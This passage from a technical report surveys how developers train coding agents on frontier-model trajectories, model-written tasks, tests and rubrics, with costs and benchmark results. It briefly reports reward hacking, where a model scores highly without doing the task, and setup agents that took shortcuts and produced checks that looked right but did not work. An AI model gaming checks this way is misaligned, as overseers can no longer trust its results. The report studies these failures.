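where h_t is everything in the run before step t. The follower's model reads the issue, the file and the test results as context, but only the tokens that the teacher wrote count towards the loss. Leaving the others out is called masking. Verma warns that a model trained on tool output learns to invent it, making up prices and confirmation pages, while the loss falls smoothly and hides the problem.

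The mask covers most of the text. In Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a large set of coding runs, the teacher wrote roughly a quarter of the tokens in an average run. Without a mask, the model would be trained mostly to predict file contents and command output.

Some developers also mask the teacher's mistakes. *SWE-Lego* (2026) searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the step that caused each one, but leaves it in the context. The student then learns to write the correction and not the mistake, which improved its score by more than two points. The method makes an exception for errors from running tests or reproducing the bug, since these are part of the job. In the calendar run, it would mask a mistyped command but keep the edit that broke a test. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a similar mask for any step whose tool call fails.

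### SWE-Gym's 491 successful runs

Before 2024, there was little data for training software engineering agents. The training portion of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, had 19,008 tasks, but it included only the final patches, without a record of the steps or a working installation to run the code. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. Each task had an issue, the code as it stood before the fix, and runnable tests. Setting up the right software versions took about 200 hours of human work.

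Pan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the SWE-Gym tasks. The models succeeded 491 times and failed 5,557 times. GPT-4o produced 424 of the successful runs and Claude 67, although Claude was the better agent. Claude solved 29.1 per cent of 230 easier tasks, and GPT-4o solved 8.3 per cent with the same settings. A successful run averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. Pan and colleagues put the usual cost of an attempt by a frontier model at $1 or more. About one attempt in twelve succeeded, so at $1 an attempt each run they kept would have cost about $12, compared with about a cent for an Alpaca example.

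Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the 491 runs almost tripled its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from other projects. Pan and colleagues then trained another copy of the Qwen model to read a run and predict whether it had succeeded. They call this copy a verifier, although it predicts the result instead of running any tests. Its score for a run is

r = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that it gives to the two answers. For each issue, the agent made 16 attempts and the verifier picked one.

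| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuned on 491 runs | 20.6 |
| The same, with the verifier choosing among 16 attempts | 32.0 |
| The same, if the verifier always chose correctly | 42.8 |

The gain from 20.6 to 32.0 per cent requires 16 times as many attempts at every issue. It also depended heavily on training the verifier on runs by the fine-tuned Qwen model itself. With verifiers trained only on runs by GPT-4o and Claude, the success rate levelled off at around 22 per cent. Adding the Qwen model's runs, labelled by whether they passed the tests, raised this to about 27 per cent with eight attempts.

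When Pan and colleagues added 868 of the agent's own successful runs to the 491 from frontier models and trained it on both, its score on SWE-bench Lite, another set of 300 issues, fell from 15.3 to 8.7 per cent. A smaller Qwen model, working in software that guided it through fixed stages, did improve without runs from frontier models, from 7.0 to 10.0 per cent. The frontier runs were therefore hard to replace in 2024, at least for an agent that had to plan its own work.

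OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure coding ability. Its audit, published in February 2026, found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. The share in the full set is probably lower, because models often failed the problems examined. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also rated the benchmark as flawed in September 2026. The SWE-Gym comparison is still fairly reliable, because it used the same tests to grade the same model before and after training. Scores of around 60 per cent from newer models deserve more suspicion, since those models may have been trained on the answers.

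### The move to open-weight teachers

Closed models generated the runs in several of the main datasets of 2025. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes training on 3,321 successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *Skywork-SWE* (2025) describes training on more than 8,000 successful runs by several proprietary models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the training runs released with SWE-smith, a project better known for its method of creating tasks.

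The largest demonstration sets of 2026 come from teacher models with downloadable weights. Together AI used Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B to make 258,134 runs, of which 155,144 passed their tests. NVIDIA released *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 207,489 runs by MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B in nine programming languages. *SWE-Master* (2026) used MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 as teachers. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) also uses Qwen3-Coder-480B, but reduces computing by generating most runs without executing any code, then adding a smaller set with real test output. *SWE-Next* (2026) still uses closed teachers, and describes 3,700 runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.

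Models trained on the outputs of open models have scored well on coding benchmarks. According to a copy of the *CoderForge-Preview* README, fine-tuning on the dataset raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23.0 to 59.4 per cent. Ahmad and colleagues' best model scored 61.7 per cent on the same benchmark but 36.8 per cent on the newer SWE-bench Pro.

Together AI spent about $130,000, or 84 cents per successful run. Almost all of this went to input tokens, because the model has to process the whole run so far at every step. It took in 452 billion tokens and generated 2.9 billion. The generated tokens cost about $6,000 at the prices Together AI used.

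### More runs and failed runs

Pan and colleagues trained on 25, 50 and 100 per cent of their 491 runs, and scores kept rising with no sign of levelling off. The returns are smaller at a larger scale. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, a study mainly from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B separately on three samples of 15,000 runs from Nemotron-Terminal, an existing dataset. The resulting models scored between 17.2 and 19.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model that Nemotron-Terminal's developers trained on 490,500 runs scored 27.4 per cent. That is a gain of about nine points for 33 times as much data, or 1.8 points per doubling, although the samples came from only one part of the dataset.

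Better tasks can improve an agent as much as more runs can. Yang and colleagues built tasks from questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, and used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher, as was done for the Nemotron samples. Trained on about 15,300 of the resulting runs, Qwen3-32B scored 24.3 per cent, around six points more than when trained on the Nemotron samples. At the rate given above, getting the same gain from more runs would take roughly ten times as much data. The LIMI project trained an agent on only 78 demonstrations.

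Most developers discard failed runs, as *FailForge* (2026) notes. Together AI trained only on successful ones because the failed runs took 18 to 28 per cent more steps, and it did not want its model to learn from long, unproductive searches. Yang and colleagues tested this choice by training models solely on failed runs, using 2,500 by DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 3.4 to 16.1 per cent, slightly above its score after training on 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller Qwen3-8B reached only 3.5 per cent, one point above its starting score. A larger model can apparently learn how to approach a task from a failed run. This doesn't show that adding failed runs helps when the training data already includes plenty of successful ones. Yang and colleagues' final dataset contained both kinds, so the score after training on it doesn't show how much the failed runs contributed.

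A follower can also train on its own model's failures, which requires no frontier outputs. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the model gets a second attempt at a task after reading its failed patch and the test feedback. After this training, the model repaired 19.0 per cent of its failures, compared with 12.6 per cent after training on second attempts without that information.

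### What a student learns from a run

A finished patch shows what to change, but not how to find the relevant code, check the change or know when the work is done. Pan and colleagues list an early Llama-based model that learned from 10,000 SWE-bench tasks and their patches and solved 1.2 to 1.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. That model was much weaker than Qwen2.5-Coder and had no tools, so the data doesn't fully explain the gap with SWE-Gym's 20.6 per cent. Still, the result suggests that training on many finished patches is not enough to make an agent.

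Agents got stuck less often after fine-tuning on frontier runs, which is the clearest sign that they learned when to change course or stop. Pan and colleagues counted a run as stuck when the model repeated an action three times in a row. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks where this happened fell from 39.6 to 21.0 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 29.4 to 23.8 per cent for the largest.

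Trajectories also contain recoveries from errors, as when the model in the calendar example sorts a copy of the list after a test fails. Yang and colleagues found little evidence that these recoveries are the most valuable part. They compared the longest and shortest of several successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 at the same hard tasks. The longest runs had more errors to recover from, but students trained on them performed slightly worse.

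They found that the choice of teacher mattered more, and that the best agent was the worst teacher. Each model in the table supplied 8,100 successful runs on the same tasks:

| Teacher | Its own score (%) | Average turns | Qwen3-8B student (%) | Qwen3-32B student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
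| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each teacher inspected files before acting on them. They measured the share of a run's actions, such as editing a file, that came after a command to inspect the same file or its directory. This share was 13.4 per cent for DeepSeek and 2.5 per cent for Claude. When they masked half of DeepSeek's relevant inspections, the larger student's score fell from 20.6 to about 17 per cent, while masking the same number of randomly chosen inspection steps lowered it only to 19.1. Claude can presumably guess a file's contents correctly more often than a small model can, so a student that copies Claude in skipping inspections will often guess wrong.

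Much of Claude's disadvantage disappeared when Yang and colleagues prompted it to inspect the relevant files thoroughly before changing anything. The larger student's score rose from 15.4 to 19.5 per cent, and Claude's own success rate on the tasks from 88.7 to 95.4 per cent. A rival developer can therefore get more from each frontier run by asking the teacher to work in a way that its student can follow.

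The comparison also includes only tasks that all four models had solved, so the students never saw Claude solve one that DeepSeek couldn't. A developer trying to catch up would most want a frontier teacher for those harder tasks. A fair test of a frontier model's value would include them, even though the weaker teachers would have no successful solutions to demonstrate.

### Why the customer must see the tool calls

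The model behind an agent usually runs on the provider's servers, but the software that carries out its commands, called a harness, often runs on the customer's machine. The model has to send each command in a form the harness can execute, and the harness runs it and returns the output for the next step. A customer who runs the harness and saves the commands and outputs has the whole trajectory except for any reasoning the provider hides.

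Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that Claude now summarizes its internal reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. But developers also train on runs without long reasoning, such as those that Qwen3.5-122B generated for Open-SWE-Traces. They can also ask a model to explain its work in its visible output. The harness in Yang and colleagues' study requires the model to provide an analysis and a plan along with its commands at every turn. These explanations need not match the hidden reasoning, but a student model can still learn from them.

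A provider could run the tools on its own servers instead, but customers would then have to upload their code, which many companies would refuse to do, and they would still need to see the edits. Agentic work and tool use were among the main targets of the campaigns Anthropic reports, including Moonshot's and MiniMax's, but many ordinary customers also pay for them, so heavy use of a coding agent is not suspicious in itself.

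### Buying records of other people's sessions

A follower can obtain trajectories without sending a request to the frontier model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but proxy services resell it there. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this business. An Gwang-seop (2026), in a column for ZDNet Korea, puts the price at 10 per cent of the official rate. A reseller paying the official rate would lose money at that price, so resellers must have either cheaper access, such as accounts opened with stolen cards, or another source of income.

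According to Anthropic, proxy services often save their customers' exchanges with American models without the customers' knowledge, and some sell them to AI developers. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from third-party applications and routing services that had logged their users' sessions with Claude. It also accuses MiniMax of running a proxy service through a shell company to collect such records, partly because the service sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. These are claims by a competitor, and outsiders would have difficulty confirming SenseTime's purchases.

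Logs of real work include the new instructions and corrections that users send during a run. Together AI acknowledges that most people who use a coding agent step in this way, and that open datasets, including its own, contain no such messages. A model trained only on those datasets may do badly when a user interrupts it. But logs rarely come with tests or a copy of the code, so the buyer has to guess whether the work succeeded, for instance from the user's next message. Logs may also contain a company's private code or personal details.

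Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that this trade is hard to stop because the original users are legitimate. Their requests concern their own work and give no sign that anyone will train on the replies. Closing a reseller's accounts only prevents further collection. Hiding the model's reasoning offers some protection here too, because an intermediary can record only what passes through its servers.

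## SWE-smith and frontier models as authors of tasks, tests and rubrics

Together AI needed tasks for its agent to attempt before it could collect its 258,134 agent runs. Reinforcement learning depends on tasks even more than fine-tuning does. A frontier model can write these tasks, as well as the unit tests or rubrics used to score attempts at them.

### Why training uses up tasks

A task teaches a model nothing when every attempt gets the same score. With eight attempts per task and a success rate of p, the chance of getting at least one success and at least one failure is

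1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

A task can be too easy for training as well as too hard. When the model solves a task half the time, 99 per cent of its sets of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. Once it solves the task 95 per cent of the time, about two thirds of the sets contain no failures and have no effect on training. The developer therefore has to keep finding harder tasks as the model improves.

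Making coding tasks by hand is slow. SWE-bench's developers looked for past GitHub changes that fixed a reported issue and came with new tests. For Flask, a tool for building websites, they started with 2,434 changes. Only 107 met their criteria, and they could get the old code running for 11 of those. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SWE-smith* that this took 38 hours, or nearly three and a half hours per task. Their own method, also called SWE-smith, produced 267 Flask tasks in 47 minutes.

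### How SWE-smith breaks working code

Yang, Lieret and colleagues, mostly at Stanford and Princeton, got the current version of a project running and then put many bugs into it. The usual approach is to find an old bug first and then reconstruct the software around it.

An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet installed each project and ran its tests, at an average cost of 72 cents. One of the researchers then read the agent's work, picked out the commands that had succeeded and checked that more than 80 per cent of the tests passed. The researcher gave up on 17 projects and kept 128. All the tasks from one project share an installation, so the dataset takes 295 gigabytes, compared with six terabytes for SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks.

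Suppose one of these projects contains a function that merges overlapping time intervals. OpenAI's o3-mini can rewrite it with a subtle bug, for instance by leaving out the line that sorts the intervals. It can also write the function afresh from its name and description, and may accidentally introduce a bug, or it can undo an improvement that a programmer once made to the code. A simple program can introduce bugs without a language model by deleting a loop or changing a plus to a minus. The researchers also combined several bugs into one task.

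SWE-smith ran the project's tests on the broken code and kept a bug only if it made at least one previously passing test fail. Of the 100,074 candidates, 50,137 met this condition and became tasks. The frontier model introduced the bugs, but the project's own programmers had written the tests that score the solutions. The correct solution is known in advance because it is the original code.

Finally, a language model wrote the issue text from the bug, one of the failing tests and the test output. For the interval function, the model might write that bookings no longer merge when entered out of order, and add a few lines of code that reproduce the problem. The prompt included an instruction not to explain the cause.

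SWE-smith cost $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work to build. Writing the bugs cost $1,000, the installations $160, and issue text for about 10,000 of the bugs $200. Issue text for the rest would have cost roughly another $1,000 at 2.5 cents each, bringing the cost of a complete task to just under five cents.

### Whether the bugs needed o3-mini

Yang, Lieret and colleagues tested most of their methods separately. They took 1,000 tasks of each kind, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 507 successful runs from each set. The last column gives the resulting scores on SWE-bench Verified:

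| Source of the bug | Tasks | Candidates kept (%) | Cost per candidate (cents) | Student's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model inserts a bug | 17,887 | 56.0 | 0.38 | 5.7 |
| Model rewrites the function | 4,173 | 35.0 | 3.93 | 8.8 |
| Model undoes a real change | 2,344 | 33.8 | 5.53 | 9.2 |
| Program alters the code | 15,641 | 40.2 | 0 | 8.6 |
| Several bugs combined | 10,092 | 96.9 | 0 | not tested |

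Each score has an uncertainty of 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the free bugs were about as useful as the best ones from o3-mini. The cheapest o3-mini bugs were clearly worse. A rival developer would therefore have lost little by not using a proprietary model for this step.

The issue text seems to matter a little more. In a similar comparison, the student scored 7.7 per cent with model-written issues, 7.8 per cent with the original GitHub issues and 6.4 per cent with fixed templates, though these differences are also within the margin of error. Any competent model could probably write such text today.

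### What the trained model's score includes

SWE-smith's best-known result also depends on proprietary models for its training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied most of the runs in the final training set, with a few from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks and succeeded 36 per cent of the time. Yang, Lieret and colleagues kept at most three runs per task, because training on too many runs at easy tasks had made the student model worse. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the remaining 5,016 runs raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by 33.4 points, to 40.2 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2 per cent with the same agent software.

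Each attempt could cost up to $2, so the maximum for all of them was about $36,000, far more than the tasks had cost. The researchers trained the student on Claude's demonstrations and did no reinforcement learning, so the 40.2 per cent result doesn't show how much a follower would gain from the tasks alone.

A comparison with SWE-Gym doesn't settle this either. The SWE-smith student scored 28.2 per cent after training on 500 runs, and the SWE-Gym student scored 20.6 per cent after training on 491. But Claude produced most of the SWE-smith runs, while GPT-4o, a weaker agent, produced most of SWE-Gym's. The two projects also used different agent software.

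### AceCoder's unit tests

SWE-smith used tests that already existed, but most programming exercises have none. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o-mini to write them. They started with 124,006 Python questions and answers from public datasets. The model rewrote each question in the style of a coding interview, then generated about 20 tests for it without running any code.

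Many of these tests were wrong. To find them, Zeng and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write a program for each question and removed every test that the program failed. If fewer than five tests remained, they dropped the question because it was probably too ambiguous. This left 87,149 questions and 1.38 million of the original 2.26 million tests, an average of 16 per question.

For reinforcement learning they kept the hardest quarter of the questions. The model wrote eight programs for each one, and a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training took six hours on eight H100 GPUs. The table gives the average of nine scores from four coding benchmarks:

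| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base | 44.4 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.9 |

The base model's large gain is quoted more widely. Its score rose from 53.0 to 78.0 on HumanEval Plus, a set of short function-writing exercises, but did not improve on LiveCodeBench's contest problems. It also finished below the version that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, which gained only 0.7 points from the same training. Training with the tests therefore replaced much of ordinary post-training at very little cost, but did little for a model that had already been through it.

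Zeng and colleagues also used the tests to train a model that predicts whether a program is correct, and tried its predictions as the reward. With this reward the base model averaged 49.1, compared with 52.3 when the reward came directly from test results. They suspect reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task properly. This can also happen with a fixed set of tests, but they are harder to fool than a learned score.

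### Rubrics from GPT-4o, grades from an open model

When no program can check the responses to a request, such as one for advice, a rival developer can use a frontier model to write a rubric and a model on its own machines to grade the responses. Shen and colleagues did this with 4,000 user requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b decided during training whether each response met each criterion.

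GPT-4o finishes its work on each request before training starts, but refining a rubric takes several calls. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro first write four sample answers each, and GPT-4o then splits any criterion that more than two of these answers meet. In a rubric for travel advice, "suggests suitable places" might become "suggests places open in winter" and "keeps within the stated budget". The procedure drops criteria that repeat others or that favour an answer from the small Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

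Training with these rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's reward by up to 160 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for simpler ones. A higher reward only means that the model satisfies its rubrics better, so separate tests are more informative. On HealthBench Hard, the model gained 16.0 points for following instructions and 12.5 for completeness, but only 5.5 for accuracy. That pattern makes sense if training with rubrics mostly teaches a model what to include in an answer.

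A bad rubric can be worse than none. When GPT-4o wrote criteria without seeing any sample answers, its accuracy on JudgeBench fell by almost 13 points to 42.9 per cent, worse than guessing. Refined rubrics raised its accuracy, but the gain was 11 points smaller when all the samples came from GPT-4o. The rubrics evidently improved when GPT-4o was given strong answers from another model, so a follower may want access to two frontier models. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that rubric-guided training needs a reliable grader as well as a reliable rubric. An open-weight grader that misapplies a good criterion still gives the wrong reward.

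### Forty scored attempts from one purchase

A follower can reuse a task for as long as its model has something to learn from it. If the model makes eight attempts at a task in each of five passes through the data, one purchase yields

8 attempts × 5 passes = 40 scored attempts

At just under five cents per task, 40 attempts at each task work out to about an eighth of a cent per scored attempt. All 50,137 SWE-smith tasks would yield about two million scored attempts. With a frontier grader, the follower would have to pay for each score separately. Rubrics multiply the saving because each attempt needs a decision on every criterion. Forty attempts at each of 4,000 requests, with 20 criteria per request, require 3.2 million decisions, all of which the open-weight grader can make.

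The forty attempts are not equally useful. If the model's success rate on a task rises from 20 to 95 per cent over the five passes, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure falls from 83 to 34 per cent. The follower must also pay to run its own model. Together AI's agent runs cost about 50 cents each, so 40 attempts would cost about $20, roughly 400 times the price of the task.

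Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, bases its argument in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* on this. It says that mass-produced tasks are less varied and give weaker reward signals than handmade ones, and predicts that AI companies will come to spend surprisingly large sums on each task. Mechanize has a financial interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports part of it. When a developer spends $20 on attempts at a task, saving a few dollars on the task itself is a bad bargain if the task is faulty.

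### Wrong tests and visible answers

Running a solution against the tests, as Zeng and colleagues did, catches many errors, but the filter throws away correct tests if Qwen's program is wrong. It also keeps a wrong test if Qwen and GPT-4o-mini make the same mistake, such as forgetting that two intervals may share an endpoint. Zeng and colleagues trained their scoring model with and without filtering and had each version pick the best of 16 programs. Filtering raised the average benchmark score from 45.2 to 47.7 for programs by Llama 3.1 8B, and from 56.6 to 57.6 for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

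Tests can also be too strict. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), which describes a system for generating command-line tasks, warns that tests written after the reference solution can fit that solution too closely and reject other valid ones. A test for the interval function might require a list of pairs in a format the task never mentions. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a model rewrites the instructions, solution, tests and software installation together, and the developers keep a task only if the solution passes the tests. This check catches tasks that don't work at all, but not tests that are too strict, because the reference solution passes those too. The prompt forbids hidden requirements, but a model may fail to detect one it has added.

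A different weakness of SWE-smith is that the failing tests stay in the project, where the agent can find and run them. Yang, Lieret and colleagues say that this makes the tasks unsuitable for evaluation. It may also teach the student to rely on supplied tests, which real users' bug reports rarely include. When they trained the student on issue text that contained a failing test, it tried to reproduce the bug itself in only 127 of 500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 379 after training on ordinary issue text.

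Alibaba's Qwen team removed the revealing test files when it extended SWE-smith and similar datasets to about 800,000 tasks (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026). The team also built a second set of tasks from real changes on GitHub, but the agents that set up the software sometimes took shortcuts and produced checks that looked right but didn't work. The team filtered these out automatically, trained a dedicated model to build better installations, and used another agent to remove ambiguous tasks and tests that didn't match the task. People Epoch AI interviewed about RL environments consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a mark of quality, and said it was hard to produce more tasks without lowering the standard.

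### Tasks that the author cannot solve

Zeng and colleagues' filter removed 30 per cent of the questions. Some were ambiguous, but others may have been too hard for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the filter doesn't distinguish between the two. A follower that checks tasks this way risks discarding the difficult ones it most needs.

*AutoGym* (2026) notes that most systems write a task before confirming that it has a valid solution. Its developers instead start with a blueprint of the possible solutions and the criteria for checking them, then build the environment around it. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), several open-source agents attempt each task, and the developers use the results to decide whether to accept or revise it. A successful attempt proves that a task is possible, but if every agent fails, the task may be either broken or valuable.

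SWE-smith largely avoids this difficulty because breaking code is easier than repairing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 17 per cent of the tasks that a difficulty model had rated hard, yet each has a known solution. A model can therefore set coding tasks beyond its own ability, provided it starts from working software. The method doesn't help with work for which no finished example exists.

### Narrow variety

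Models tend to repeat themselves when they invent tasks. Yang, Lieret and colleagues found that o3-mini mostly inserted simple mistakes in assigning variables, even though the prompt suggested many kinds of bugs. This lack of variety probably explains why those bugs made the worst training data. With the number of runs fixed at 700, the student's score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects, so going from 25 to 50 projects helped about as much as going from 50 to 100.

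More tasks of the same kind may not help much. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) found that students trained on SWE-smith did slightly worse than those trained on SWE-Gym under the same conditions, even though SWE-smith has about twenty times as many tasks. The developers conclude that real data is inherently more effective than synthetic data. That goes further than their evidence, since SWE-bench Verified consists of real GitHub issues and so favours training on similar ones. They were also promoting their own collection of real tasks, which raised a Qwen3 model's score from 22.0 to 64.0 per cent.

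Other 2026 projects generate the whole environment, so they are not limited to existing code. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a model invents a scenario such as an online shop, writes ten tasks for it, and then writes the database and tools the tasks require. If the code fails, another model call summarizes the error and suggests a fix. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a similar approach for web browsing. A model writes each task together with a program that marks attempts pass or fail by inspecting the final state of the site. Both methods can produce many kinds of task, but an invented shop is likely to be tidier than a real one. To prevent repetition, *Agent World Model in the Wild* selects the proposals least similar to existing tasks.

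### Blocking a task writer

Requests for tests, bug reports and deliberately broken code are hard to distinguish from ordinary software work, since programmers routinely break their own code to check that their tests detect the bugs. A high volume of requests may reveal that a rival is collecting training data, and Anthropic reports that rivals have generated tasks in bulk with Claude. But SWE-smith used o3-mini for only about 50,000 requests, at a cost of about $1,000, and many legitimate customers exceed that.

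Proprietary models are also becoming less necessary for this work. The Qwen team used its own Qwen3-Coder-480B to demonstrate solutions to its tasks, and the random code changes in SWE-smith need no language model. Yang, Lieret and colleagues have published their tasks and the software that makes them, so another developer can start from 50,137 finished tasks without using OpenAI's models.

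## Claude, GPT and Gemini as graders in reinforcement learning

A follower buys a task once but pays a frontier grader for every new answer its model writes. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader, and academic and commercial researchers have openly used GPT and Gemini models the same way.

### How four scores become an update

Take again the interval-merging function and its rubric, with five points for handling unsorted input, three for a correct explanation and two for clear names. The follower's model writes four answers, and the grader decides which criteria each one meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the company Scale AI, define the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

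r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then gives each answer an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.29:

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
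| 1 | All three | 1.0 | 1.37 |
| 2 | Unsorted input, names | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| 3 | Explanation, names | 0.5 | −0.34 |
| 4 | Names | 0.2 | −1.37 |

The update changes the model's parameters in the direction that increases the average of Aᵢ × log π(yᵢ|x), where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer. It makes the first two answers more likely and the other two less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the model receives no indication of which sentence earned the points. Shan and Shao give the usual objective, including the penalty for drifting from the starting model, as

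average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where KL measures how much the model's probabilities now differ from the original ones, π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Only score differences within a group affect the advantages, so a uniformly strict or lenient grader does no harm. Marking all four answers down by 0.1, for example, would leave every advantage unchanged. An inconsistent grader does more damage. If it wrongly credited answer 4 with a correct explanation, that answer's advantage would rise from −1.37 to −0.86, and answer 2's would fall from 0.34 to 0.12 although its score had not changed.

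### What a rubric adds to a grader

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, separately on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the grader. GPT-4o had written the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, using a reference answer to each question. Rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. One question, for example, is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The essential criteria are to apply the right formula, which gives a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, and to recommend only about 150 at first. Explaining the danger of correcting too quickly earns fewer points.

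The researchers tried two ways of scoring. In one, GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion separately and the formula above combined the verdicts. In the other, it read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating did better overall, and it is also much cheaper. Each of the 300 training steps used a batch of 96, with 16 answers per question. If the batch size counts questions, the model wrote

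96 × 16 × 300 = 460,800 answers

The single rating takes one call per answer, while separate verdicts would take about 3.5 million calls.

For comparison, Gunjal and colleagues also trained models using ratings given without a rubric, ratings based on a comparison with the reference answer, and ratings from one generic rubric for all questions. Rubrics written for each question produced relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA Diamond over ratings given without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may reflect its preferences. GPQA Diamond largely avoids this problem because it is a multiple-choice test.

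A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 for testing, helps to explain where the gain came from:

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8 |
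| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9 |

The best rubrics beat the plain rating by 12.0 points, but showing the grader a reference answer gained 7.8 of those points. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the grader what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed grading against reference answers, which is hard to reconcile with a difference of 0.3 points.

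They also claim that rubrics reduce the need for a large grader. To test this, they trained models on medical questions with four different graders:

| Grader | Trained with rubrics (%) | Trained without rubrics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7 | 22.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter grader improved by 4.7 points with rubrics and came within 1.2 points of GPT-4o-mini. The other results are less convincing, because rubrics made almost no difference with the 14-billion-parameter grader, which did worse than the smaller one, and the gap between the best and worst graders narrowed only from 3.4 points to 2.9. The comparison supports using an open-weight grader in place of a cheap proprietary one, but it included no large frontier model, so it can't show what the strongest graders would add.

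The choice of model to write the rubrics also had a modest effect. Without reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2 per cent and Qwen 7B's to 31.9 per cent. When o3-mini wrote the rubrics, giving it the reference answers raised the score from 32.4 to 35.9 per cent. A rival developer with good reference answers may gain more from them than from using a better model to write the rubrics.

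### The price of 12,800 graded answers

Rao and Callison-Burch report that grading cost about $12 for 50 training steps in a small run with their Autorubric software. Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model. The researchers used 402 prompts with detailed instructions, each with expert-written criteria, and kept 81 for validation.

The batch size was 32 and the group size 8. The batch must count prompts, because 50 steps made five passes through the 321 training prompts, or about 32 prompts per step. The model therefore wrote

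32 prompts × 8 answers × 50 steps = 12,800 answers

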